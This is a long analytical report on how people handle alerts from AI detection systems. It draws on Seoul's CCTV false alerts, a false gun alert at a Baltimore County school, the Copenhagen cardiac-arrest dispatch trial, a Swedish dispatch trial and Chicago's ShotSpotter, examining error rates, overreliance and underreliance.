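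Detection software can create a lot of work for operators, as it did in Seoul. About 57,000 of the city's 120,000 cameras had the software at the end of 2025, and at one point they produced 4.54 million false alerts a month. If the 1,200 cameras per operator refer to people on duty, there were about 100 operators, and each received a false alert roughly every 57 seconds, day and night. Checking each alert for thirty seconds would have taken more than half of the operators' time. The city says that a year of retraining reduced the number to 350,000 a month, which on the same assumption is one every 12 minutes per operator.

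In another Newspim report, 조 says the software misidentified, for example, two people walking with their arms around each other's shoulders as a fight, and someone lying on exercise equipment in a park as a person who had collapsed. To reduce such errors, the city retrained the software and adjusted its settings for individual locations. The city has not announced a figure for events the software misses.

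It does report that "accuracy" rose from 36% to 81%, but does not define the term. If accuracy means the share of alerts that were correct, 4.54 million false alerts at 36% imply about 2.6 million correct ones a month, and 350,000 false alerts at 81% imply about 1.5 million. In that case the software also stopped reporting about a million real events a month, although many of them may have been trivial, such as a person loitering.

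The successes the city publicises are individual cases. *서울시, ‘상황읽는 생성형 AI’ CCTV 도입* (박, 2026) reports one from December 2025, in which the software flagged a person who had collapsed on a ventilation grate. An operator called the police, and the person got home safely. The alert worked as it should, but the case doesn't show how many other people who collapsed were missed by the software.

Seoul now hopes that generative AI will help. A pilot in Yeongdeungpo district uses a vision-language model, which describes a scene in words, on 90 camera channels, and the city aims to extend the approach to all districts by 2030. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that the software will rank alerts by priority and give reasons for them. An operator can compare a reason such as "two men are pushing each other" with the picture, but the reason could also make a wrong alert more convincing.

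### What operators no longer see

An operator who can see all the feeds can still check one that has no alert. Under strict selective monitoring, that feed isn't on the screen, so in practice nobody watches it. Neither training nor distrust of the software will then help the operator find someone the software has missed.

Supporters of the software can reply that nobody was watching most of these feeds before. Smart City Korea makes a similar argument, noting that displays rotate through the cameras, so operators find out late about anything that happens between turns. If an operator with 1,200 cameras sees 16 at a time and the display changes every 20 seconds, a full rotation takes 25 minutes. A two-minute fight would have about a 9% chance of appearing on the screen, and even a mediocre detector would do better.

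The reply is weaker for events that last. A man who collapses and lies on the ground for an hour will appear on screen at least twice. If the operator has a 64% chance of noticing him each time, the rate Tickner and Poulton found with sixteen monitors, he has an 87% chance of noticing him at least once. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% would miss the man more often. The 87% overstates the operator's chances, because a man who looks like a heap of clothes the first time will probably look like one the second time. The detector would also usually raise the alert within seconds, which could decide whether the man survives a cardiac arrest.

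Rotation and software also miss different people. Under rotation, whether someone appears on the screen depends largely on timing, so everyone has some chance of being seen. Software tends to fail repeatedly on the same kinds of scene, and it may never flag a person in a kind of trouble it has no category for.

Operators also use judgment in moving between cameras, as the official in Nonsan explained and the recordings from Tayside showed. The city of Gangneung, which has 2,292 cameras, credits its operators' close watching for much of what the cameras achieve. AsiaToday's *강릉시 CCTV 1분기 분석해보니...관제사 ‘예리한 눈’ 덕봤다* reports that in one quarter the footage contributed to 540 arrests, and that in 52 cases the centre helped police pursue a suspect straight from the scene. The figures don't show how many of the 52 an operator spotted first. Even so, live watching had some benefit that a comparison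 with unwatched feeds leaves out.

So the reply holds for short events on cameras that operators rarely choose to watch, which are probably most of the cameras in a large network most of the time. A city could test it by having people review a random sample of the footage the software did not select. No South Korean city appears to have published such a test, or a record of how many operators it cut or reassigned after installing the software. The clearest documented change in staffing is on the bridges, where rescuers stopped watching cameras and went back to rescue work.

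The effect on skill is also undocumented, but employers differ in how much skill they think the job needs. Smart City Korea lists differences in operators' experience as a problem, and stable monitoring despite staff turnover as a benefit of the software. The private security company S-1 takes almost the opposite view. Dong-Ilbo's *AI가 수상한 낌새까지 포착…수초 내 보안요원 출동* (2026) reports that the company's software settles about 78% of 2.5 million signals a month by itself, and that the operators who judge the rest must have at least three years' experience of responding to incidents in person.

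A municipal operator who starts work under selective monitoring may never learn to choose which of hundreds of feeds to watch. Seoul still needs operators who can do that, because about 63,000 of its cameras have no detection software.

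## The cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School

A wrong gun alert can do far more harm than a wrong alert about someone on a Seoul bridge. On the evening of 20 October 2025, police officers with drawn guns confronted four teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, because software had wrongly flagged a bag of crisps in one boy's hand as a firearm. Safety staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

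### Who sees a gun alert, and when

The school district introduced the software, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, in 2023. Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023) reports that the contract is worth $2.66 million and runs until May 2027. The software searches frames from the schools' existing cameras for people and the objects around them. It has covered every school since spring 2024. The district says it uses over 7,000 cameras, while Maryland's inspector general for education says it uses 9,500.

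Two groups of people check what Omnilert's system flags. Omnilert's own reviewers look first, unless the customer has chosen to do that review itself. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that Omnilert's team had reviewed the Kenwood image. *AI in School Security* (Igbonoba, 2025) describes how this review works at a competitor, VOLT AI, whose reviewers watch a few seconds of video on either side of the flagged moment and make what the founder calls a "split-second decision". If Omnilert's reviewer thinks the image could show a gun, the alert goes to the district's safety department, whose staff either validate it and notify the police or cancel it.

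Other people receive the alert at the same time as the safety department, before the department has judged it. The Kenwood alert went to five people from the school system and ten from the county police, according to The Baltimore Banner's report on the inspector general's findings. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the notices to other staff as "for awareness purposes". If the safety department cancels the alert, the same people get a second message, but the first stays on their phones, and someone who has read only that one can still call the police.

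### From 7:04 to 7:23

The official timeline is in the October update, which the district issued jointly with the county police and county councilman Julian Jones. The students sued in November 2026. International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* summarises their complaint, which adds details that no court has yet tested.

| Time (pm) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
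| About 6:30 | Taki Allen, 16, and three friends are waiting for a lift home after football practice | Complaint |
| Shortly before 7:04 | The software flags Allen's bag with a confidence rating of 90%, and Omnilert's team approves the alert | Complaint |
| 7:04 | The alert goes out for review | Official timeline |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police department liaison review the alert and cancel it | Official timeline |
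| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct | Official timeline |
| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers | Complaint |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Official timeline |

Allen said about eight police cars came, while the complaint puts the number at six or more. Officers made him kneel and handcuffed him. The students say the police handcuffed and searched all four of them, but CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that officers detained four and searched one. The officers found no gun. As they left, according to the complaint, one officer thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

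The complaint identifies the police liaison who helped cancel the alert as a sergeant. So at least one person in the police department knew the alert was false about 15 minutes before the department sent officers to the school. According to the district's timeline, nobody took further action "in the Omnilert system" after the cancellation. That appears to be true, because everything that followed happened outside it, by phone and through police channels.

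### A missed message, and perhaps some bias

The inspector general's account suggests that the main failure was in communication. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation. She told them she noticed the cancellation only after trying to contact safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the school grounds. If she had read it at 7:06, she would probably not have contacted the resource officer, and there is no sign that anyone else was about to do so.

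Lon Engel, the students' lawyer, gives a different version in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. He says the principal overrode the cancellation, which implies that she knew about it. The complaint, as International Business Times UK summarises it, claims only that she did not acknowledge the notice. The inspector general's version seems to rest partly on the principal's own account, so the court may reach a different conclusion.

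Automation bias is harder to establish. Omnilert's reviewer approved a wrong alert, but the company says that its system sends people anything that could be a firearm. A reviewer working to that standard would forward a doubtful image even without trusting the software too much. Outsiders can't judge how doubtful this image was, because an Omnilert spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the company's privacy policy prevented it from sharing the picture. The spokesperson also said that most people would still think it looked like a gun even knowing that it wasn't one. The police showed the picture to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips. The three people who cancelled the alert took no more than two minutes to reject it.

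The principal looked at the video too, and still reported the alert. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a second-hand account, reports that she told the resource officer the object "might not" be a weapon. If that is accurate, she was unsure about the alert rather than simply accepting it, and she passed the question to a police officer, as many people would if they thought there was even a small chance of a gun at their school. The alert could still plausibly have biased her, because it led her to look for a gun in a picture where she might otherwise have seen a boy with a snack.

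Any doubt she expressed was lost by the time the call reached patrol officers, who were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon". Engel says they had the picture and failed to review it before drawing their guns. After the search, one of them told the students that "AI is not the best", according to the complaint as quoted in The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. If that officer already knew that an AI alert had prompted the call, a low opinion of such alerts did not prevent an armed response. Officers probably treat a reported gun as real until they have checked, whether a person or a machine reported it.

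Automation bias may therefore have made the alert harder to dismiss, but the missed cancellation better explains why the correct decision had no effect. Better-calibrated trust in the software might not have stopped the principal from calling.

### Fifteen ways to reach the police

In the earlier worked example, a false alert could reach the emergency call centre only if the operator confirmed it. In Baltimore County, any of the 15 recipients could send it on, whatever the safety department had decided.

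Engel says the county has 12 false alerts a day. This is not an official count, but it fits with the "thousands" of alerts the inspector general reported. Suppose each alert goes to 15 people, and each of them wrongly reports only one false alert in 100,000 to the police. There would then be a mistaken police response about every 18 months, which is roughly how long every school had had the system when officers came to Kenwood. If only three people received each alert, the interval would be more than seven years. The error rate is hypothetical, but the comparison shows how sending alerts to more people raises the risk of a mistaken response, even when each person is careful.

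Charles County, also in Maryland, uses Omnilert but sends the alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner. He also said the district had had no false positives, though he described contacting parents about flagged pupils who turned out to have toy weapons, which he presumably does not count as false positives. The Baltimore County district's spokesperson declined to compare the two systems but noted that her district has far more students.

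Sending alerts to only a few people also makes mistakes harder to catch. If the security team wrongly cancels an alert about a real gun, nobody else knows there was an alert to question. A principal on site may recognise the pupil or know that the drama club is rehearsing with a prop rifle, but that knowledge would be most useful to the people deciding whether to cancel. The principal can share it with them without having a separate way to contact the police.

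Unlike the reviewers in Seoul, the reviewers here probably did not have too many alerts to handle. Twelve alerts a day at two minutes each would take 24 minutes. The burden may be greater for people who receive alerts but do not have to judge them. If the ten police recipients get every alert in the county, they see a dozen a day that somebody else almost always cancels, and they could easily stop reading both the alerts and the cancellations.

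### Responses from the company, the county and the families

Omnilert expressed regret but initially defended the process, telling CNN that it had "functioned as intended", in a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025). Myriam Rogers, the superintendent at the time, likewise said in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that the program had done what it was supposed to do by signaling an alert for people to check. Both were right about the steps up to 7:06, but the district's choice of who would receive the alerts was as much a part of the system as the detection model.

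The district's spokesperson initially said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer. Three days after the incident, the spokesperson clarified that administrators should work directly with central security staff. If the spokesperson could misstate the protocol, the principal may well not have known it that Monday evening.

The police said officers had "responded appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, said in effect that the information was no excuse, because no threat had justified pointing eight guns at a 16-year-old. Allen later went into therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him. Jones, a former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that when something goes really wrong, "you have multiple failure points". He and another councilman, Izzy Patoka, asked for a review.

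Davis also believes that race played a part. Allen and his three friends are Black. The inspector general reported in November 2025 that the software "did not show any bias", because it considers objects and not a person's race or gender, and that it had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. This is limited evidence, because a detector can make more mistakes about one group than another without any information about race, for example if its training images show dark-skinned hands less clearly. Ruling this out would require comparing false-alert rates across groups, and the reported findings include no such comparison. Davis has also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which concerns her judgement and cannot be settled by testing the software.

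### Retraining and a lawsuit

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train executive staff and the police twice a year. Investigators could not confirm the district's claim that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, because the district supplied no attendance records. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that investigators were also concerned that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

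The district said it would adopt the recommendations. It had already retrained all administrators and its police partners, and reminded resource officers of the after-hours procedure. In October, it had told administrators to take any concerns directly to senior district staff. These measures depend on people remembering what to do during a rare and frightening event. The app and a shorter list of recipients would make the mistake harder to repeat, but the district does not appear to have published how many people now receive an alert.

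Parker and Pryce reported in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained* that leaders in both Baltimore City and Baltimore County proposed reviews of AI security contracts. The city's schools use a different company, Evolv, under a $5.5 million deal. City council members held a hearing on both companies' systems in January 2026.

On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal, a district safety official and police officers. They allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. They want damages and an order barring the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols. The complaint quotes messages in which the principal and the resource officer laughed about the mistake after the search. Omnilert apologised to the students and said that what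 they went through should not have happened and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The district and the police declined to comment on the suit.

### The gun that produced no alert

Omnilert justifies its readiness to send alerts by saying that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. Its software had missed one nine months before the Kenwood incident. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and wounded others before killing himself. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* reports that the school had Omnilert's software, which gave no alert before the shooting.

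The Nashville school system said the gun had not been close enough to the cameras for an accurate reading, according to Ars Technica's *School shooting survivor sues AI gun detection firm*. A survivor, Antonyous Henin, has sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. He alleges that the system had known limits related to camera placement and lighting, NDTV reports.

A lower threshold catches more guns and produces more false alerts like Kenwood's, but it can prevent another miss like Antioch's only if the software has something to detect. The software can't find a gun under a jacket, and a lower threshold may do little for one that occupies a few pixels at the far end of a cafeteria. Those cases need more cameras, better-placed ones or another kind of check, such as a metal detector at the door. A school can therefore have frequent false alerts and still be poorly protected against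 a gunman who hides his weapon until he starts shooting.

No independent body appears to have published the sensitivity or specificity of the camera systems sold by Omnilert or its main competitors. Omnilert has claimed that its software can distinguish guns from phones, hand tools and office objects. Ken Trump, a school safety consultant, told Igbonoba that the market is largely unregulated, and he recommends third-party assessments before schools buy these systems.

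The nearest thing to an independent figure comes from the inspector general, who found that fewer than 1% of the alerts in Baltimore County required notifying the police. An alert that needs no police response isn't necessarily a detector error, so this finding doesn't establish a false-positive rate of 99%, as the students' lawyers and The New Republic claim. In the Texas district that Igbonoba describes, VOLT's system flagged a toy gun, a theatre prop sword and a color guard rifle, all of which look like weapons. Based on the Baltimore County figure, a recipient should still expect fewer than one alert in 100 to need the police, even if the software rates its confidence at 90%.

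Twelve false alerts a day across 7,000 cameras is only one per camera every 19 months. But real guns in schools are so rare that nearly every alert can still be wrong.

If Omnilert's reviewers, who make the first human check, approved all the alerts that staff received, more than 99% of the alerts they passed on did not need the police. Their approval adds little to the case for an armed response, even though the company described the Kenwood image as "verified". The inspector general's figure doesn't measure how often the software misses a gun, because it counts only alerts. To measure misses, someone would have to carry replica guns past the cameras in an empty school, at different distances and in different light, and record how often the software detected them.

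## The Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts for dispatchers

In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, dispatchers seem to have sometimes missed a cardiac arrest while a correct alert was on their screen. This is the opposite of the mistake at Kenwood, where the principal reported an alert that trained reviewers had already rejected. Because the trial was randomised, its evidence is stronger than any on camera alerts in South Korea or Maryland.

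In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, but a caller who starts chest compressions can keep some of it moving until the ambulance arrives. Survival falls by about 10% for every minute without help, according to *Detecting Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Using Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the European Emergency Number Association and the software's maker, Corti. The dispatcher therefore has to recognise the arrest quickly from what a frightened caller says, and the caller may mistake gasping for breathing. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, dispatchers fail to recognise up to a quarter of these arrests during the call.

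### A new estimate every second

Copenhagen's emergency medical service covers 1.8 million people and takes about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Its dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training for the job. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* that the software produces a new estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest for every second of conversation, based on everything the caller and the dispatcher have said so far. The estimate might be low when a woman says her husband has fallen in the kitchen, and rise when she adds that he doesn't answer and is making a snoring noise. Once the estimate passes a preset threshold, a conspicuous alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen.

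Accounts of what dispatchers had to do after an alert differ slightly. Blomberg and colleagues write that dispatchers could ignore the alert but, if they followed it, had to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, describe a protocol that required dispatchers to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing before deciding how to respond. The difference matters because sending both vehicles ties up two crews, whereas asking again takes a few seconds.

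### Half of the alerts suppressed

The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the software flagged an eligible call, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher would see the alert. The system recorded when each suppressed alert would have appeared. The trial randomized 5,242 calls, 2,581 with alerts shown and 2,661 with alerts suppressed.

The researchers then checked the calls against the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry and excluded 4,588 of them, nearly all because there had been no arrest. Other exclusions included calls in which someone had started resuscitation before phoning. That left 654 confirmed arrests. The P values below give the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the alerts had no effect.

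| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 | |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | .15 |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes | .90 |
| Dispatcher started resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | .47 |
| Average time to those instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes | .82 |

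The timing is the clearest sign of underreliance. On average, dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared, while those who saw none recognised it 22 seconds after the suppressed alert would have appeared. If dispatchers had been acting on the alerts, those who saw them should have recognised the arrest much sooner.

In another 22 calls, a correct alert was on the screen, but the dispatcher never recognised the arrest. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. They do not report how many alerts dispatchers dismissed outright, so in some of these calls the dispatcher may have asked about breathing again and received a misleading answer.

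In the group with alerts, dispatchers recognised 296 cardiac arrests but started resuscitation instructions in only 206 calls. A better detector would not help the other 90 patients, about four times as many as the 22 whose arrests dispatchers missed. Some of the gap was unavoidable, since 17 callers in this group could not reach the patient.

### When ignoring a correct alert is reasonable

Blomberg and colleagues also compared the software with dispatchers on all 169,049 calls it processed, including 1,110 about confirmed cardiac arrests. The last two rows show approximate counts calculated from their percentages.

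| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |
| Arrests caught | 940 | 860 |
| False alarms | 4,400 | 700 |

The software caught about 80 more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did and raised about 3,700 more false alarms. Dispatchers would learn from experience that an alert was usually wrong. They saw only about five alerts a day across the whole centre, so volume was not a problem as it was in Seoul.

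The 17.8% overstates how useful an alert was to a dispatcher who did not already suspect an arrest. About 65% of the 4,283 false alerts in the two groups concerned calls that got a full cardiac arrest response anyway, presumably because the patient was gravely ill in some other way. Obeying every alert would have changed the response to the other 1,519 calls and led dispatchers to recognise the 54 arrests they missed. So when an alert contradicted the dispatcher's judgement, it was correct in roughly 54 of 1,573 cases, or 3.4%. A dispatcher has some reason to believe a caller who says the patient is breathing, rather than an unexplained alert.

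But being usually right is a poor test when the errors have such different consequences. If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full response, an increase of 2.7% on 56,449, or about three a day. That is 28 ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. If recognising those 54 arrests had saved five people (an invented figure), each life saved would have required about 300 extra journeys. Many ambulance services would accept that if they had vehicles to spare, but when every ambulance was out, other patients would wait longer.

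Dispatchers already accept a similar trade-off in their own judgements. A researcher told VJNeurology that dispatchers on a medical helpline identified 52.7% of strokes, and that only 17.1% of the strokes they suspected were real. That positive predictive value is almost the same as the Copenhagen software's for cardiac arrest. The researcher wanted some false suspicions because a stricter approach would miss more strokes. Perhaps dispatchers find it easier to act on their own suspicions because they know what prompted them.

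Asking the caller again about breathing is the better response to most alerts. It would be a small burden even if 29 of every 30 such questions were unnecessary. Dispatchers who ignored an alert were therefore reasonable not to send a full response at once, but much less reasonable not to ask about breathing again.

### How much the null result can show

Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, the gap between the software and dispatchers in their earlier study. They calculated that they needed 712 confirmed arrests but got 654. The target was a bigger problem than the shortfall. The software had flagged every analysed call, and dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5% of the arrests in those calls, so a 10-point gain was impossible even if dispatchers acted on every alert.

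By a standard calculation, the counts are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 6.8. That range excludes the 9.5-point gain that following every alert would have produced, so dispatchers clearly did not follow them all. The alerts could still have prevented up to about 70% of the misses. If the true gain is the 2.6 points observed, a trial of this size would detect it only about one time in four. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting it would need about 1,700 confirmed arrests in each group, which would take seven years at the rate Copenhagen collected them. The trial therefore found no significant improvement, but it did not show that alerts do not help.

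The sample also left out many of the calls in which dispatchers most needed help. Dispatchers missed about 250 confirmed arrests across all processed calls, but only 54 of these were among the 654 arrests analysed, which means they missed about 196 of the other 456 (43%). Part of this high miss rate may come from counting recognition differently in the two analyses. But the software gave no alert for about 170 arrests, and those calls may have been hard for people too. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) summarises a later analysis that associated the Copenhagen software's misses with misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing and language barriers, any of which could also mislead a dispatcher.

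The comparison was also limited because the same dispatchers handled both groups of calls. If seeing alerts taught them what an arrest sounds like, or if they listened more carefully because they knew about the study, recognition would have risen in both groups and the comparison would not show it. One aim listed in the registry entry, which Syfrah reproduces, was to separate the effect of the alerts from that of dispatchers' increased focus. The trial could isolate the effect of seeing an alert during a particular call, but it had no group of dispatchers who never saw alerts.

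The software was also down for about a quarter of all calls because the servers were too small for the load. Blomberg and colleagues found the downtime spread evenly over arrests and other calls, so it should not have biased the comparison. But if the software missed every arrest during downtime, its sensitivity over the whole period was about 64%, below the dispatchers' 77.5%. Half of the remaining alerts were suppressed, so a dispatcher would have seen one in only about a third of arrests. The absence of an alert was therefore weak evidence that a caller was not describing an arrest. That probably protected dispatchers against complacency, but seeing so few alerts also gave them few chances to learn when the software was right.

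The main analysis could not detect overreliance, because the researchers had removed the false alerts before comparing the groups. They report how many false alerts received less than a full response, but only for both groups combined. If false alerts had led to full responses more often when dispatchers saw them than when the system suppressed them, that would have been a sign of automation bias. Copenhagen's records should still contain the data for that comparison.

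### Regular use, workshops and pilots

Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021) report in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* that Copenhagen put the software into regular use in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial's results appeared in print. Their team of philosophers, lawyers, doctors and engineers assessed the system against the European Union guidelines for trustworthy AI, whose requirements include human oversight, transparency and accountability. They describe the work as a self-assessment done jointly with the system's main stakeholder, and two staff members of the Copenhagen service are co-authors. This arrangement gave the assessors good access but made their work a weaker check than an outside audit.

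The assessment identified the lack of explanations as an ethical issue and a possible reason dispatchers disregarded alerts. Amann and colleagues developed this argument from four online workshops, which included two of the system's initiators. They suggest that dispatchers distrusted the software because it raised so many false alerts and gave neither a reason nor a level of confidence. A dispatcher who disagreed with an alert could only follow or reject it, and remained responsible for the outcome either way. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from experts, and researchers would have to interview dispatchers for evidence about their own reasons.

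One such plan came from the Welsh Ambulance Service. In *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) proposed interviewing people in the service about the safety of cardiac arrest alerts and building a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Two co-authors worked for Corti. The protocol contains questions and methods but no findings.

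Amann and colleagues think that highlighting the words that led to an alert could help the dispatcher judge it, since the dispatcher might notice a phrase they had dismissed a minute earlier. Amann and colleagues also cite experiments in which explanations did not make people more likely to follow a system, and sometimes made wrong predictions harder to spot. A dispatcher has little time to read an explanation during a call.

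They go further and suggest that, when the software doesn't explain its alerts, patients might do best if dispatchers followed it most of the time and watched only for gross errors. They base this partly on the software being better than dispatchers at detecting arrests. It did recognize a larger share of arrests, but more than 80% of its alerts were false, so dispatchers who usually followed it would treat many calls as cardiac arrests when there was none.

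Blomberg and colleagues recommend improving the software's specificity, which would make alerts more worth following but could also lead dispatchers to rely on them too much. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a study of junior doctors in Australia, raises the possibility that people under time pressure will accept AI alerts automatically once most of them are right. If 90% of cardiac arrest alerts were correct, dispatchers might start to skip the question about breathing.

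The pilots in France and Italy tested the software's detection but not how dispatchers responded to it. EENA and Corti describe them as real-time pilots, but the published results come from recorded calls. In Lombardy, the software detected 3.9 percentage points more arrests than call-takers had across 3,265 calls. In Haute-Savoie, in the French Alps, it was trained on most of a set of 2,069 calls and tested on 232, where it reduced undetected arrests by 5.5 percentage points and was 2.5 times as fast on the more complex calls. These gains assume that call-takers would have accepted every correct alert, but dispatchers in Copenhagen did not.

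Arrests were also far more common in the recordings than in ordinary calls, making up 42% of the Italian calls compared with 0.7% in Copenhagen. EENA reports an accuracy of 86.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.49%, which imply that the software's sensitivity in Italy was about 73% and that about 94% of its alerts were correct. At Copenhagen's base rate, only about 12% of its alerts would be correct. The Italian call-takers had a false-positive rate of 0.53%, so the software's extra detections would again have come with many more false alarms.

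At the end of 2019, the French centre was training its staff and expected to start using the software live in early 2020. The Italian service planned to run it in the background first if the project continued.

Publicity for the software has tended to blur the difference between what it detects and what dispatchers do. *Artificial intelligence detects cardiac arrest in emergency calls*, published on CORDIS, the European Commission's site for research results, claims that the software reduced undetected arrests by 43% in a study of nearly 110,000 Danish calls. That study was retrospective, so the software did not help dispatchers recognise any of those arrests sooner. In the randomised trial, the share of arrests that dispatchers missed was 27% lower with alerts, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

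### A Swedish tool that dispatchers followed

Lee and colleagues searched for studies of AI in emergency medical dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026. They found 18, of which only two were randomised trials, the Copenhagen trial and one in Sweden. None of the eleven studies that developed new models tested them on independent data from elsewhere. In a separate Swedish study that they summarise, software recognised cardiac arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. They rated that study at high risk of bias, and it could not show whether faster detection changes what a dispatcher does.

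The second randomised trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), studied how dispatchers choose between two or more waiting low-priority patients when one ambulance becomes free. At two Swedish dispatch centres, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the screen then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. After discussing the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls, the dispatcher sent the ambulance.

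The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went to the patient who later had the worst early-warning score, a measure based on vital signs such as pulse and breathing. Ties also counted as correct. The analysis covered 1,245 of these situations between February 2021 and December 2024.

| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 660 | 585 |
| Ambulance sent to the patient the tool ranked highest | 80.9% | 54.0% |
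| Correct decisions | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| Median time from selecting the patients to dispatch | 96 seconds | 202 seconds |

Choosing at random would have been correct in 55.7% of cases, so neither group did very well. But the dispatchers clearly used the advice. Following it every time would have brought the share of correct decisions to 72.2%, so they achieved about 60% of the possible gain. They overrode the tool in about 126 situations, and following it each time would have produced about 26 more correct decisions.

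The kind of decision dispatchers faced may explain much of the contrast with Copenhagen. The Swedish dispatchers asked for the advice when they had to choose someone, much as an airport screener must pass or stop every bag, and following it did not require an extra ambulance. The Copenhagen alert appeared unrequested during a conversation, and acting on it could mean taking two crews off other work.

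The Swedish tool also displayed a confidence level, red for high and orange for low, which is one of the features Amann and colleagues wanted for Copenhagen. The top-ranked patient was the right choice in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones, so the colours were informative. But dispatchers followed the tool about equally often in both, 81.7% and 80.3% of the time, so in this trial at least, the colours did not help them decide when to trust it.

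The gain is uncertain. Its P value was .047, and Spangler and colleagues say changing the random seed used to fill in missing data can make the result non-significant. They stopped before reaching their target of 1,500 situations because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. There are also signs that dispatchers who were assigned no advice tried again, hoping to get it. If so, they wanted the tool's help, but their retries weakened the randomisation. Lee and colleagues rated this trial at high risk of bias and found "some concerns" about the Copenhagen trial.

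The Swedish trial also offers a rare but weak measurement related to deskilling. Spangler and colleagues checked whether dispatchers' unaided decisions improved over nearly four years, in case they were learning from the tool, and found no trend in either direction. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large decline. At the lower end of its range, the odds of a correct decision would more than halve by the end of the period. Dispatchers also used the tool only about 40 times a month across the trial, and because of the randomisation they made about half of those decisions without its advice, whereas in ordinary use it would advise on every one.

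## Gunshot sensors that send police in Chicago

Chicago used ShotSpotter, a microphone-based gunshot detection system, on a large scale until September 2024. A police order required an immediate dispatch when the microphones picked up what seemed to be gunfire, even if nobody had called, whereas dispatchers in Copenhagen could ignore a cardiac arrest alert. ShotSpotter's maker, SoundThinking, supplies about 170 cities.

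### From a bang to a patrol car

The microphones sit on utility poles and street lights. According to the NYPD's policy on the system (NYPD, 2026), at least three sensors must pick up a sharp, sudden sound before it goes to a human reviewer. The system locates the sound mainly by comparing arrival times. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if one microphone picks up a bang half a second before another, the source is about 170 metres closer to the first. All the points that fit this difference lie on a curve. A third microphone gives another curve, and the bang came from near where the two cross.

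Software then classifies the sound as gunfire, fireworks or something else, and an employee in a company review centre listens to the recording and looks at its waveform. The Associated Press obtained the confidential document that guided this review. Reviewers could overrule the software in either direction. They considered whether the sound had the rhythm of gunfire and whether its waveform looked like "a sideways Christmas tree", but a compelling recording could outweigh everything else. They can also note signs of an automatic weapon or several shooters. The company aims to alert the police within 60 seconds of the shot.

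In 2021, ShotSpotter told the Associated Press that its reviewers disagreed with the software about 10% of the time. In one Chicago case, the software classified a noise as a firecracker with 98% confidence, but a reviewer relabelled it as a gunshot. Prosecutors used the ShotSpotter data to charge Michael Williams with murder. He spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence.

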